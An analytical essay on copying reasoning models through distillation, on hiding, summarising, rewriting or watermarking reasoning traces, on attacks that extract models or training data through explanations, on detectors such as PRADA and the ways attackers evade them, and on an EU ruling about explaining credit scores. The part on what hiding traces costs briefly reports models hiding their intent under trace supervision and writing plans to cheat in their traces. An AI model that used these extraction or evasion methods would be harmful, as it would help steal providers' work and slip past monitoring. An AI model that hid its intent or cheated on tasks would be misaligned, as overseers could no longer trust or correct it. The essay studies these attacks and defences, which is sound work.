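Suppose a student model has to learn to multiply 17 by 24. If the training example contains only the answer, 408, the student has to produce it at once, with the fixed amount of computation a model does for each token. A reasoning trace breaks the problem into steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and then the sum of the two. A small model can do each step, and it can read the earlier results when computing the next.

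A trace also contains many more tokens to learn from. At each token, training compares the student's prediction with what the teacher wrote and adjusts the weights to make the teacher's token more likely. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, measure the strength of this correction by the gradient g at the student's logits:

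$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

Here p_i is the probability that the student gives to token i, and y is the token the teacher wrote. If the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is 0.015 when the teacher wrote the first token and 1.715 when the teacher wrote the second. The student therefore learns most from tokens to which it gave a low probability. Ding and colleagues found that many of these were in phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" that interrupt a reasoning model's output.

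*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compares training student models on a teacher's answers alone with training them on both its traces and answers. The teacher was R1, a reasoning model with open weights and visible traces that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and the students were a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama scored 42.1% before this training, 44.0% after training on answers alone and 59.6% after training on both. On JEEBench, which covers mathematics, physics and chemistry, Qwen scored 28.3% before training, 21.6% with answers alone and 43.7% with both.

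The questions and the teacher were the same in both conditions, so the traces themselves added about 16 points in the first case and 22 in the second. Traces did not help Llama on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It scored 13.1% before training and just under 10% after training, with or without traces.

### How providers came to show summaries

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI decided not to show the raw traces. Willison (2024) quotes its reasons in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The company wanted to be able to monitor the traces, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to follow its policies or please users. But without that training, the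 traces might contain material it did not want users to see.

OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the traces. Willison, a software developer, takes the second reason to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on its traces. The monitoring argument doesn't depend on whether hiding traces prevents copying. In later research, OpenAI found that strong supervision of the trace can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.

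*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 newsletter article from Asimov's Addendum, reports that o1's ordinary users saw a summary of the reasoning trace, while developers paid for every reasoning token and did not get even a summary. OpenAI advised those developers to allow for about 25,000 reasoning tokens on suitable prompts.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now typically return an answer with a short summary of the reasoning and hide the full trace. Zhang and colleagues found that summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that the hidden traces were typically about four times as long. But Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reported recovering hidden traces from all three companies' services and disclosed the problem to them.

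### False explanations that still teach

A trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that when a user asks a model to explain itself, the model simply generates more text. It has no record of the weights and internal results behind its first answer, so it can't report them. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real, but it had invented them.

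Sarkar wrote before reasoning models appeared, and his argument applies less directly to their traces. A reasoning model generates the trace first and uses it as input when generating the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. But the reasons in the trace may not be the ones that led to the answer. For example, a model could get the answer from a hint in the question and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint.

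A student can still learn from such a derivation. If a model remembered that 17 × 24 is 408 and then wrote out the multiplication, the trace would be a false account of how the model got the answer, but a correct lesson in multiplication. An auditor who wants to know why a model turned down a loan needs a true account, while a copier needs only steps that lead reliably from questions to correct answers. Doubts about whether traces show how a model reached its answers therefore do little to reduce their value for copying.

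### The distillation reports of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording of sensitive questions |
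| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning in multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision; later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of tools in multi-step tasks |

If Anthropic's list of targets is complete, requests for reasoning traces made up at most about a fifth of these exchanges, and probably much less. MiniMax, which accounts for almost four fifths of the total, targeted coding and tool use. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1%, and some of its requests had other purposes. Moonshot tried in a later phase to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, but Anthropic gives no separate count for that phase.

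Even the smallest campaign was large enough to matter. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that tens of thousands of traces can bring a student model close to its teacher's reasoning ability, and OpenThoughts, a public dataset for training reasoning models, has 114,000 examples.

DeepSeek's requests also show the limits of hiding traces. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. Claude's reply could serve as training data even though it would not have been a record of its hidden trace. Other prompts had Claude grade answers by a set of criteria, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in training its own model. Hiding traces prevents neither use. It also does little to protect the coding and tool use that MiniMax wanted, because a provider has to return the code and actions that customers pay for.

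Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which it says the attacks make more necessary.

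Two other American companies made similar accusations that month, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article on the national-security law website Just Security. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models and said that such attacks had increased over the past year. Neither the article nor Anthropic's post includes a response from the accused companies.

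Similar reports from three companies make it more likely that the campaigns took place, although all three are competitors of the accused. The reports don't establish how much the copiers gained. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. A count of exchanges doesn't show how many ended up in training data or how well the resulting models would have performed without them.

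The article also addresses the charge that American companies are hypocritical, since they trained their own models on material from the internet, often in ways that may have broken websites' terms. Elon Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale. The article argues that the use of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts makes the two cases different, and that the government's interest in security doesn't depend on the companies' innocence. The dispute over who was in the wrong doesn't affect whether Anthropic's account is accurate.

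American policymakers soon took up the accusations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites a House bill against the theft of AI models and a White House memorandum on distillation by adversaries, both from April 2026.

### Inventing the missing traces

A copier who sees only answers and summaries can train a model to write plausible traces to go with them. Zhang and colleagues call this Trace Inversion. They first collected traces for 10,000 questions from an open reasoning model and had another model summarise each one. They then trained a third model, the inverter, to work backwards from the question x, the summary b and the answer y to the trace t, by minimising the average of

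$$-\log p(t \mid x, b, y)$$

Next, they sent 10,000 different questions to the target model and had the inverter write a trace for each of its answers. Finally, they trained the student on the invented traces and the target's answers.

With GPT-5.4 mini as the target, the Llama student reached 52.4% on MATH500, compared with 16.4% when Zhang and colleagues trained it on only the target's summaries and answers. The 16.4% is a poor baseline, however, because Llama scored 42.1% before this training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the other comparisons. The "small open model" is a version of R1 with 1.5 billion weights.

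| Training data for the student | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 71.2 | 16.6 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0 | 68.4 | 6.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4 | 19.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Small open model's own traces | 48.8 | 63.2 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| Invented traces, inverter trained on small open model | 48.3 | 73.2 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
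| R1's own traces | 59.6 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 43.7 |
| Invented traces, inverter trained on R1 | 52.4 | 76.0 | 19.9 | 43.7 |

The 52.4% is a poor measure of how much GPT-5.4 mini contributed, because the inverter in that experiment had learned from R1, which is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini (91.6% and 91.4% on MATH500). Someone with R1's traces could have trained Llama on them directly and reached 59.6% without sending any requests to OpenAI.

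The small open model is a better test because it is much weaker than the target. It scores 32.6% on JEEBench, while GPT-5.4 mini scores 85.1%. Llama did no better on MATH500 when trained on the invented traces than when trained on the small model's own. Qwen scored 10 to 12 points higher with the invented traces, but mostly because the small model's traces had made it worse. Training on the invented traces raised Qwen's original scores by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench.

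A clean measurement would require feeding the same inverter correct answers to the same questions, but from another source. Zhang and colleagues came close by using R1 instead of GPT-5.4 mini as the target. With the inverter trained on the small model, R1's outputs produced better students than GPT-5.4 mini's in three of the four columns. The copier could therefore have done about as well with an open model as with the commercial one.

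The experiments with R1 as the target also show how much protection hiding the traces gives, because R1's real traces are available for comparison. The next table gives the change in the student's accuracy from before training, in percentage points. The last two rows use inverters trained on the small open model.

| What the copier sees | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
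|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace and answer | +17.5 | +1.0 | +7.2 | +15.4 |
| Summary and answer | +8.1 | +0.6 | +7.6 | +8.0 |
| Answer only | +2.7 | −4.8 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

With only the answers, the copier gained almost nothing. Adding summaries raised the scores by 5 to 8 points, which is the marginal leakage of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces doesn't prevent reasoning ability from being copied. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that summaries leak a useful amount, while answers alone leak little to a copier who has only a weak model to learn from. A copier with a strong open model can do better, but most of the improvement may come from that model.

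The method could become more effective at a larger scale. When GPT-5.4 mini was the target and the inverter was trained on R1, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 requests to 80.8% with 15,000. Some of the rise may come from R1, because each additional request gives Qwen another trace in the style the inverter learned from R1. Ten thousand requests cost only $173.28. At that rate, 150,000 requests, the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, would cost about $2,600.

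The invented traces only partly resembled real ones. For R1, the inverter trained on the small model wrote about 4,970 tokens per trace when given summaries, while the real traces averaged 6,130. It scored 53 out of 100 for token overlap, compared with 35 for a model that was asked for a trace without this training. No one outside OpenAI can make this comparison for GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues argue that resemblance matters less than whether the student improves.

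### Changing a trace before showing it

A provider could also show its traces but alter them first so that they make poor training data. Two early methods interfered with how the teacher chose its words, which damaged the text. Hartman and colleagues give examples with repeated words and sudden changes of topic. When they applied one of these methods, antidistillation sampling, at its strongest setting to a model with 7 billion weights, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 88.9% to 11.4%. Three newer methods edit the trace after the model has finished it.

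PART, the method of Ding and colleagues, rewrites self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" as plain statements and moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them. This order is familiar to readers, who are used to seeing a theorem before its proof. But a student model trained on such text has to output 408 as the product of 17 × 24 before it has worked out 340 and 68, which a small model often can't do. A model with 1.5 billion weights can do the editing, which adds about 4% to the computation of a model such as R1.

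Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rewrite each trace so that student models would learn poorly from it. To find the best instruction for the rewriter, they had another model propose candidates, trained small student models on the resulting traces and favoured the instructions whose students performed worst.

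Hartman and colleagues remove thought anchors, the sentences with the most influence on the rest of a trace. A transformer runs many attention operations in parallel, and some of them repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences. The method scores each sentence by how much of this attention it receives from later ones. It first deletes sentences that express uncertainty, then plans and self-checks, starting with the highest-scoring sentences in each group. It keeps the problem statement and the final answer. Scoring takes one extra forward pass per trace.

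| | PART | Trace rewriting | Thought-anchor removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the student | 6 to 12 points, averaged over four tests | up to 61%, leaving accuracy below 20% | grows with the number of sentences removed |
| Effect on the teacher's answers | none | accuracy rose | none |
| Loss to the reader | little, in a survey of 31 people | unclear, since the steps must teach badly | quality score of 4.62 out of 5 fell to 2.56 with up to 30 sentences removed |
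| Signs of editing | far fewer words such as "Wait" | the method aims for natural text | text becomes less predictable |

PART does the least harm to students. A Qwen student with 32 billion weights scored 54.17% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on the original traces and 46.88% after training on PART's. AIME has 30 problems, so the loss is about two problems. Averaged over the four tests, the same student scored 63.7% with PART's traces, while a 14-billion-weight student scored 60.8% with the originals. A copier could therefore make up for the damage by training a larger model. Training on more data was less effective, since students trained on many edited traces still did worse than students trained on fewer original ones.

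Trace rewriting did much more damage in its tests, but the students had only 1 to 3 billion weights. The teacher had 7 billion, and the rewriter was a stronger model with about 120 billion. Ma and colleagues explain that the teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company that protects its most capable model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so rewriting might not improve accuracy and could even introduce errors.

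Copiers may try to repair the traces. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased their edited traces or had the students focus on the most informative steps, the students did even worse. A copier could instead discard the traces and generate new ones from the answers. Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of every defence that alters traces, but in their tests, a copier with a weak model gained little from answers alone.

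### What readers lose when a provider edits a trace

The survey of PART's readers compared 50 original traces with versions edited by PART and with summaries. Each participant judged four pairs. Most rated PART's version about as informative as the original and clearly more informative than the summary. The survey did not test whether participants could find an error in the reasoning.

Trace rewriting raises a more basic problem, because reasoning corrupt enough to mislead a student model could also mislead a person. Ma and colleagues require each rewritten trace to keep its meaning and lead to a correct answer, yet they suggest that the better student models did worse because they learned the corrupted reasoning patterns more effectively. A correct final answer would make the corrupted reasoning harder to notice.

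Removing thought anchors leaves gaps in the argument. The quality scores in the table come from a language model, Qwen3 8B, which rated the edited traces for coherence, fluency and completeness. Quality fell slightly, to 4.34, when the method removed up to five sentences. The loss was greater for short traces. On school mathematics problems, removing up to ten sentences lowered the score from 4.89 to 3.12, and removing up to 15 lowered it to 1.73.

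The deleted sentences are often the ones a careful reader needs. A trace about a drug dose might include "Wait, I assumed that the patient is an adult." PART would turn this into a plain statement. Thought-anchor removal deletes expressions of uncertainty first, so the reader might never learn of the assumption. Ding and colleagues say phrases such as "Wait" carry little information about the reasoning, but Hartman and colleagues target such sentences because they influence what the model does next. If Hartman and colleagues are right, editing removes some of the best evidence of how the model reached its answer.

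### Detecting the edit and detecting the copy

A copier who can tell which traces the provider has edited can discard them or try to repair them. PART's edits are easy to spot because words typical of self-talk made up 2.9% of the original traces but only 0.4% of the edited ones. A simple word count identified 88.3% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate. Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage because a provider could use it to recognise a student trained on its edited traces. But a copier could run the same count before training and might have another model restore the hesitations and the original order.

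Hartman and colleagues tried to keep copiers from noticing the editing, with mixed results. By two measures of similarity, their edited traces generally stayed closer to the originals than those from antidistillation sampling did. A copier doesn't have the originals to compare against, but can measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. On competition mathematics, removing up to five sentences raised perplexity by 24%, and removing up to 30 raised it to 2.75 times the original. Antidistillation sampling raised it by less than 7%, although its repetitions are obvious to any reader.

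Ma and colleagues also describe a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a provider recognise a copy. The rewriter inserts an arbitrary association between two terms into 10% of the traces. A student trained on them learns to produce the second term when prompted with the first. For a student with 8 billion weights, five test questions were enough to detect the watermark in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. A student with 3 billion weights needed 20 questions for a detection rate of 99%. Filtering and paraphrasing the traces did not remove the watermark, and both made the students less accurate.

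A watermark could provide evidence of copying that Anthropic's post lacks, from a test that outsiders could repeat, but it wouldn't prevent the copying. The provider would need to plant the watermark before the copying began and have access to the suspected copy. Legitimate readers would also find an irrelevant statement in one trace out of ten.

### The price of hiding traces

Hiding traces also makes debugging harder for developers who never meant to copy the model. Willison called OpenAI's decision a big step backwards, because a developer could run a complex prompt and not see how the model had dealt with it. A visible trace can show that the model misread an instruction, which is then easy to correct. Without the trace, the developer has to guess what went wrong and try again, and pays for a new hidden trace each time.

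A summary restores some of this information, but it can also mislead. Hartman and colleagues cite studies in which summaries contained invented details, and note that compression can hide important steps. A reader who finds an error in a summary can't tell whether the model made it while reasoning or while summarising.

Hiding reasoning traces deprives outside reviewers of a way to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs. In separate research on supervising traces, OpenAI found that models planning to cheat on a task often said so in the trace, for example by writing "Let's hack". A reviewer who sees only the finished work may find nothing wrong with it. Even if the trace is an incomplete account of the computation, a stated plan to cheat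 is a good reason to look more closely.

Hiding reasoning traces withholds them from customers and reviewers but gives only limited protection against copying. In the experiments with R1, it made copying much less effective for copiers who had only weak models to learn from. It gives less protection when a strong open model is available, and none against copiers who want code, tool use or grades. OpenAI's case for unaltered traces also depends on someone monitoring them. If only the provider can read them, outsiders have to rely on its account of what it finds.

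## Controls on who receives explanations, and in how much detail

Suppose a bank's service returns a credit decision together with a score for each feature of the application. The bank may want to protect its model, its training records, and each applicant's private details. A control that protects one of these can leave the others exposed, and it can fail altogether if an attacker gets the explanation another way.

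Oksuz and colleagues examined both problems in a 2026 systematization that includes 25 attack studies. Thirteen concern model extraction, nine membership inference and four the reconstruction of private data, with one study counted twice. Counterfactuals appear in eight studies, and Shapley values and raw gradients in six each. Most of the targets were classifiers of tables or images. Oksuz and colleagues found little research on text or language-model interfaces, so most of this evidence applies to language models only by analogy.

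### Five routes to an explanation

The simplest way for an attacker to obtain explanations is to query a service that returns them, as the gradient and counterfactual attacks on classifiers did. A provider can defend against this by returning less detail, altering the explanations or limiting how many each customer may request.

Switching explanations off doesn't stop an attacker from computing them. Anyone who can query a model can remove parts of the input and see how the output changes, or train a copy and explain that instead. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Yan and colleagues on image classifiers in which explanations the attacker derived gave some of the advantage that the service's own explanations gave. To prevent this, a provider has to protect its predictions too.

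An attacker may also obtain a report that the service produced for someone else, as in the attack that reconstructs customers' data from Shapley values. Xuejun Zhao and coauthors, who used explanations to reconstruct images, considered attackers who steal reports from storage, intercept them or find them on social media. Query limits do little to prevent this because the victim made the request, so the provider has to treat the report as personal data.

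Developers and auditors have access to information that customers never see. Cohen and Giryes, for example, detected training records using self-influence, which measures how much a record affected the model's performance on that same record. Computing it requires access to the model and its training information.

A company may publish an explanation of the whole model, such as a simpler model that approximates it. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti found that such a model can reveal more about whose data was used to train the original than the original itself does. Once the simpler model is public, the company can't limit how often people query it.

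| Route | Controls that can help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by the service | less detailed or altered explanations, query limits for each customer | attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
| Derived by the attacker | protection of predictions as well as explanations | whatever the remaining answers reveal |
| Leaked from another user's report | login checks, encryption, deletion dates, access logs | reports that users share themselves |
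| Privileged access | tight permissions for staff and auditors | misuse by people with permission |
| Released as a public artifact | privacy tests before release | leaks that the tests missed |

### Altering the explanation

Private counterfactuals and *DeepLeak*'s changes to image explanations both reduced leakage in tests on classifiers. But slightly altering explanations can have almost no effect on an attack. In one of the attacks that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, Yan and colleagues used artificial images to train a copy of an image classifier to match the original's predictions and explanations. They then altered the explanations with a method similar to FGSM, which shifts each number slightly in the direction that should do the most damage. The attack's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on the SVHN house numbers and 0.65 points on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

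Oksuz and colleagues suggest that an altered explanation can look different and still contain enough structure for copying. The copy may instead have learned mainly from the predictions, in which case even removing the explanations would have made little difference. A related attack by Yan and colleagues makes this less likely for CIFAR-10, where adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 9.25 points. On MNIST digits, the gain was only 1.25 points.

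An attacker can also reduce random noise by averaging repeated explanations of the same input. If the noise in a score is typically 0.1, averaging 100 independent versions reduces it to about 0.01. The provider could store the first noisy explanation and return it whenever that input is submitted again, but an attacker might get around this by changing the input slightly.

### Protecting only the prediction

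*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) defends against membership inference by adding noise to a classifier's probabilities without changing its predicted class. The attacker trains a second classifier to recognise training records from the probabilities. The defender trains a similar one and searches for noise that would make that classifier do no better than guessing. The same noise will probably mislead the attacker's classifier as well.

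MemGuard adds the noise to only some of the answers, so that the average distortion stays within a budget b:

$$q\,\lVert n\rVert_1 \le b$$

Here q is the probability of adding the noise, and ‖n‖₁ is the sum of the changes it makes, ignoring their signs. For example, noise that turns probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 into 0.76, 0.15 and 0.09 makes changes that add up to 0.40. With a budget of 0.10, MemGuard can add this noise a quarter of the time. In Jia and colleagues' tests on three datasets, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of membership attacks more than earlier defences with the same average distortion did.

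MemGuard did much less against the membership attack by Liu and colleagues that uses explanations to decide which parts of a picture to alter. Oksuz and colleagues report an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with MemGuard. In a representative test without it, the AUC was about 0.915 to 0.931. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

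Oksuz and colleagues conclude that protecting the predictions doesn't protect the explanations. MemGuard does work that way, but the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the attack's success. Liu and colleagues' attack also measures how the model's confidence falls as it alters the picture, and it still worked fairly well without explanations. MemGuard may therefore have failed partly because Jia and colleagues designed it for attackers who examine a single set of probabilities, not a series. Testing the attack without explanations against MemGuard would separate the two causes.

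Withholding details of a model's predictions has mixed effects on attempts to copy the model. *ES Attack* (2020) describes training copies of image classifiers on artificial images. Rounding the probabilities that the classifier returned lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy only slightly, from 80.79% to 80.31%, while returning only the top probabilities lowered it to 69.64%. On MNIST, both restrictions made the copy more accurate.

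Returning only labels, without probabilities, can do more to hinder attacks prepared on a copy of a model than to hinder the copying itself. In experiments on digits and traffic signs, *PRADA* (2018) found that probabilities raised a copy's fidelity by at most three percentage points over labels alone. Probabilities helped more when the attacker used the copy to create images that the original would mistake for a particular class. With 50 real examples per class, these attacks on traffic signs succeeded 35% of the time with probabilities and 25% with labels. Tramèr and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from probabilities, but for simpler models.

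### Looking for unusual queries

PRADA is also the name of a detector that the same paper introduces. It examines how a customer's queries relate to one another, without judging any single query. For each new query x, it computes the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same label:

$$d_{\min}(x) = \min_{y \in G_c} \lVert x-y\rVert$$

G_c is a stored selection of the customer's earlier queries with label c. *PRADA* assumes that the distances between an honest customer's queries roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Attackers often make new queries by altering old ones in fixed steps, so the same distances recur. For example, if an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a digit by a tenth of their range, the new image is always 2.8 away from the old one.

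Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector removes extreme values and uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to score how well the remaining distances fit a normal distribution. It flags the customer if the score falls below a threshold. In an example with 200 queries to a digit classifier, the distances for real digits formed a nearly normal curve, while those for an attack had sharp spikes.

An attacker who needs few queries can finish before PRADA starts testing. PRADA compares each query with earlier ones that received the same label. The first query with each label has nothing to be compared with, so a two-class model must receive at least 103 queries before PRADA can flag anyone. Milli and colleagues copied a digit classifier with ten gradient queries, and a single exact counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear model. Oksuz and colleagues cite a warning from Aïvodji and colleagues that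 a counterfactual attack with few queries can look like ordinary use.

An attacker can also stay below the threshold by dividing queries among several accounts, such as 1,000 queries among ten. At 100 queries per account, the 20 million queries in the largest *MEGEX* attack would need 200,000 accounts, so account limits still make the largest attacks harder. But Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that some attackers can open accounts in large numbers. The provider would have to link the accounts through other evidence, such as payment details or internet addresses, before looking for patterns in their queries.

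Even a long attack from one account can go undetected if its queries have the right distribution. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA may miss an attacker who sends ordinary images from the same source as the target model's training data. *ES Attack* reports that PRADA detected none of the artificial images among 300,000 queries to a digit classifier and responded too slowly for a commercial service.

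A detector like PRADA could also flag honest customers of a language model. A customer who uses LIME to explain an answer may send 1,000 variants of the same prompt, which looks much like an attack. More customers would do this if the provider stopped returning word scores. None of these PRADA tests used a language model, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Why private training does not keep a model secret

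In its basic form, differentially private training guarantees that

$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D') \in S]$$

T is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of models that training might produce. With ε = 1, including a person's record makes any outcome at most about 2.72 times as likely. Most training methods for neural networks also allow a small probability that this limit fails.

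Private training limits how much a model depends on any one person's data. It doesn't restrict who may learn the model, so its guarantee would still hold if the company published all the weights. If private training produced a linear model with weights of 3 and −5, one gradient query would still reveal both numbers. Oksuz and colleagues likewise note that a model can still be copied after private training.

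The guarantee from private training may not cover other data used to construct an explanation, so Patel, Shokri and Zick, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, protect that data separately. Private training can also make explanations less useful. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it may move a model's decision boundary, which can make advice to rejected applicants harder to act on.

### More detail for fewer people

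Because no single control covers all five routes, a provider can give different people different explanations. Allana and colleagues recommend role-based access, query limits and monitoring. For a language model, the public might receive short summaries or word scores computed on an openly available model, which reveal almost nothing about the secret model. Auditors could receive exact scores, gradients and the original reasoning traces, while other readers would receive rewritten traces.

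This arrangement depends on knowing who the recipients are. It also creates a small group whose accounts are especially valuable to an attacker. A provider could reduce that risk by having auditors work on its own computers and take away their findings but not the raw explanations. The provider would then have to let the auditors choose their own tests, because otherwise it could steer them away from problems.

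Restricting access also takes effort. Zhao and colleagues note that providers may lack the resources to run comprehensive defences at scale, and that protecting a model can lower the quality of the service.

### When an explanation meets a trade secret

The law may require a company to give an explanation it would prefer to withhold. The leading European example is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), which concerned credit scoring rather than a generative model.

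A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had treated her as not creditworthy. But the score Dun & Bradstreet showed her indicated very good credit. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected it from having to say more.

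An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should give the customer her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check this information. These disclosures would give an attacker most of what they could learn by copying the model.

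The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the ruling can require a company to disclose information that helps an attacker copy a classifier. The risk is smaller than in the experiments, where attackers could submit invented records and request unlimited explanations. The right in this case covers a person's own data, so it gives no obvious basis for demanding explanations for invented applicants, although a group of real applicants could still pool the explanations they receive.

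If the company believes that an explanation contains a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

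This is a form of tiered access. The customer receives an intelligible explanation, and the authority or court can examine the secret details. EU data protection law requires the authority's staff to keep confidential information secret during and after their employment. Access to the secret details also lets the authority or court check whether the explanation is true. The Dun & Bradstreet customer had reason to doubt hers, but she could not test it without information the company kept secret.

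The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not cover most chatbot answers. If a lender used a language model to make such decisions, the judgment's reasoning suggests that the model's complexity would not excuse the lender from explaining them. The Court did not consider how a lender could establish which principles a language model had actually applied.
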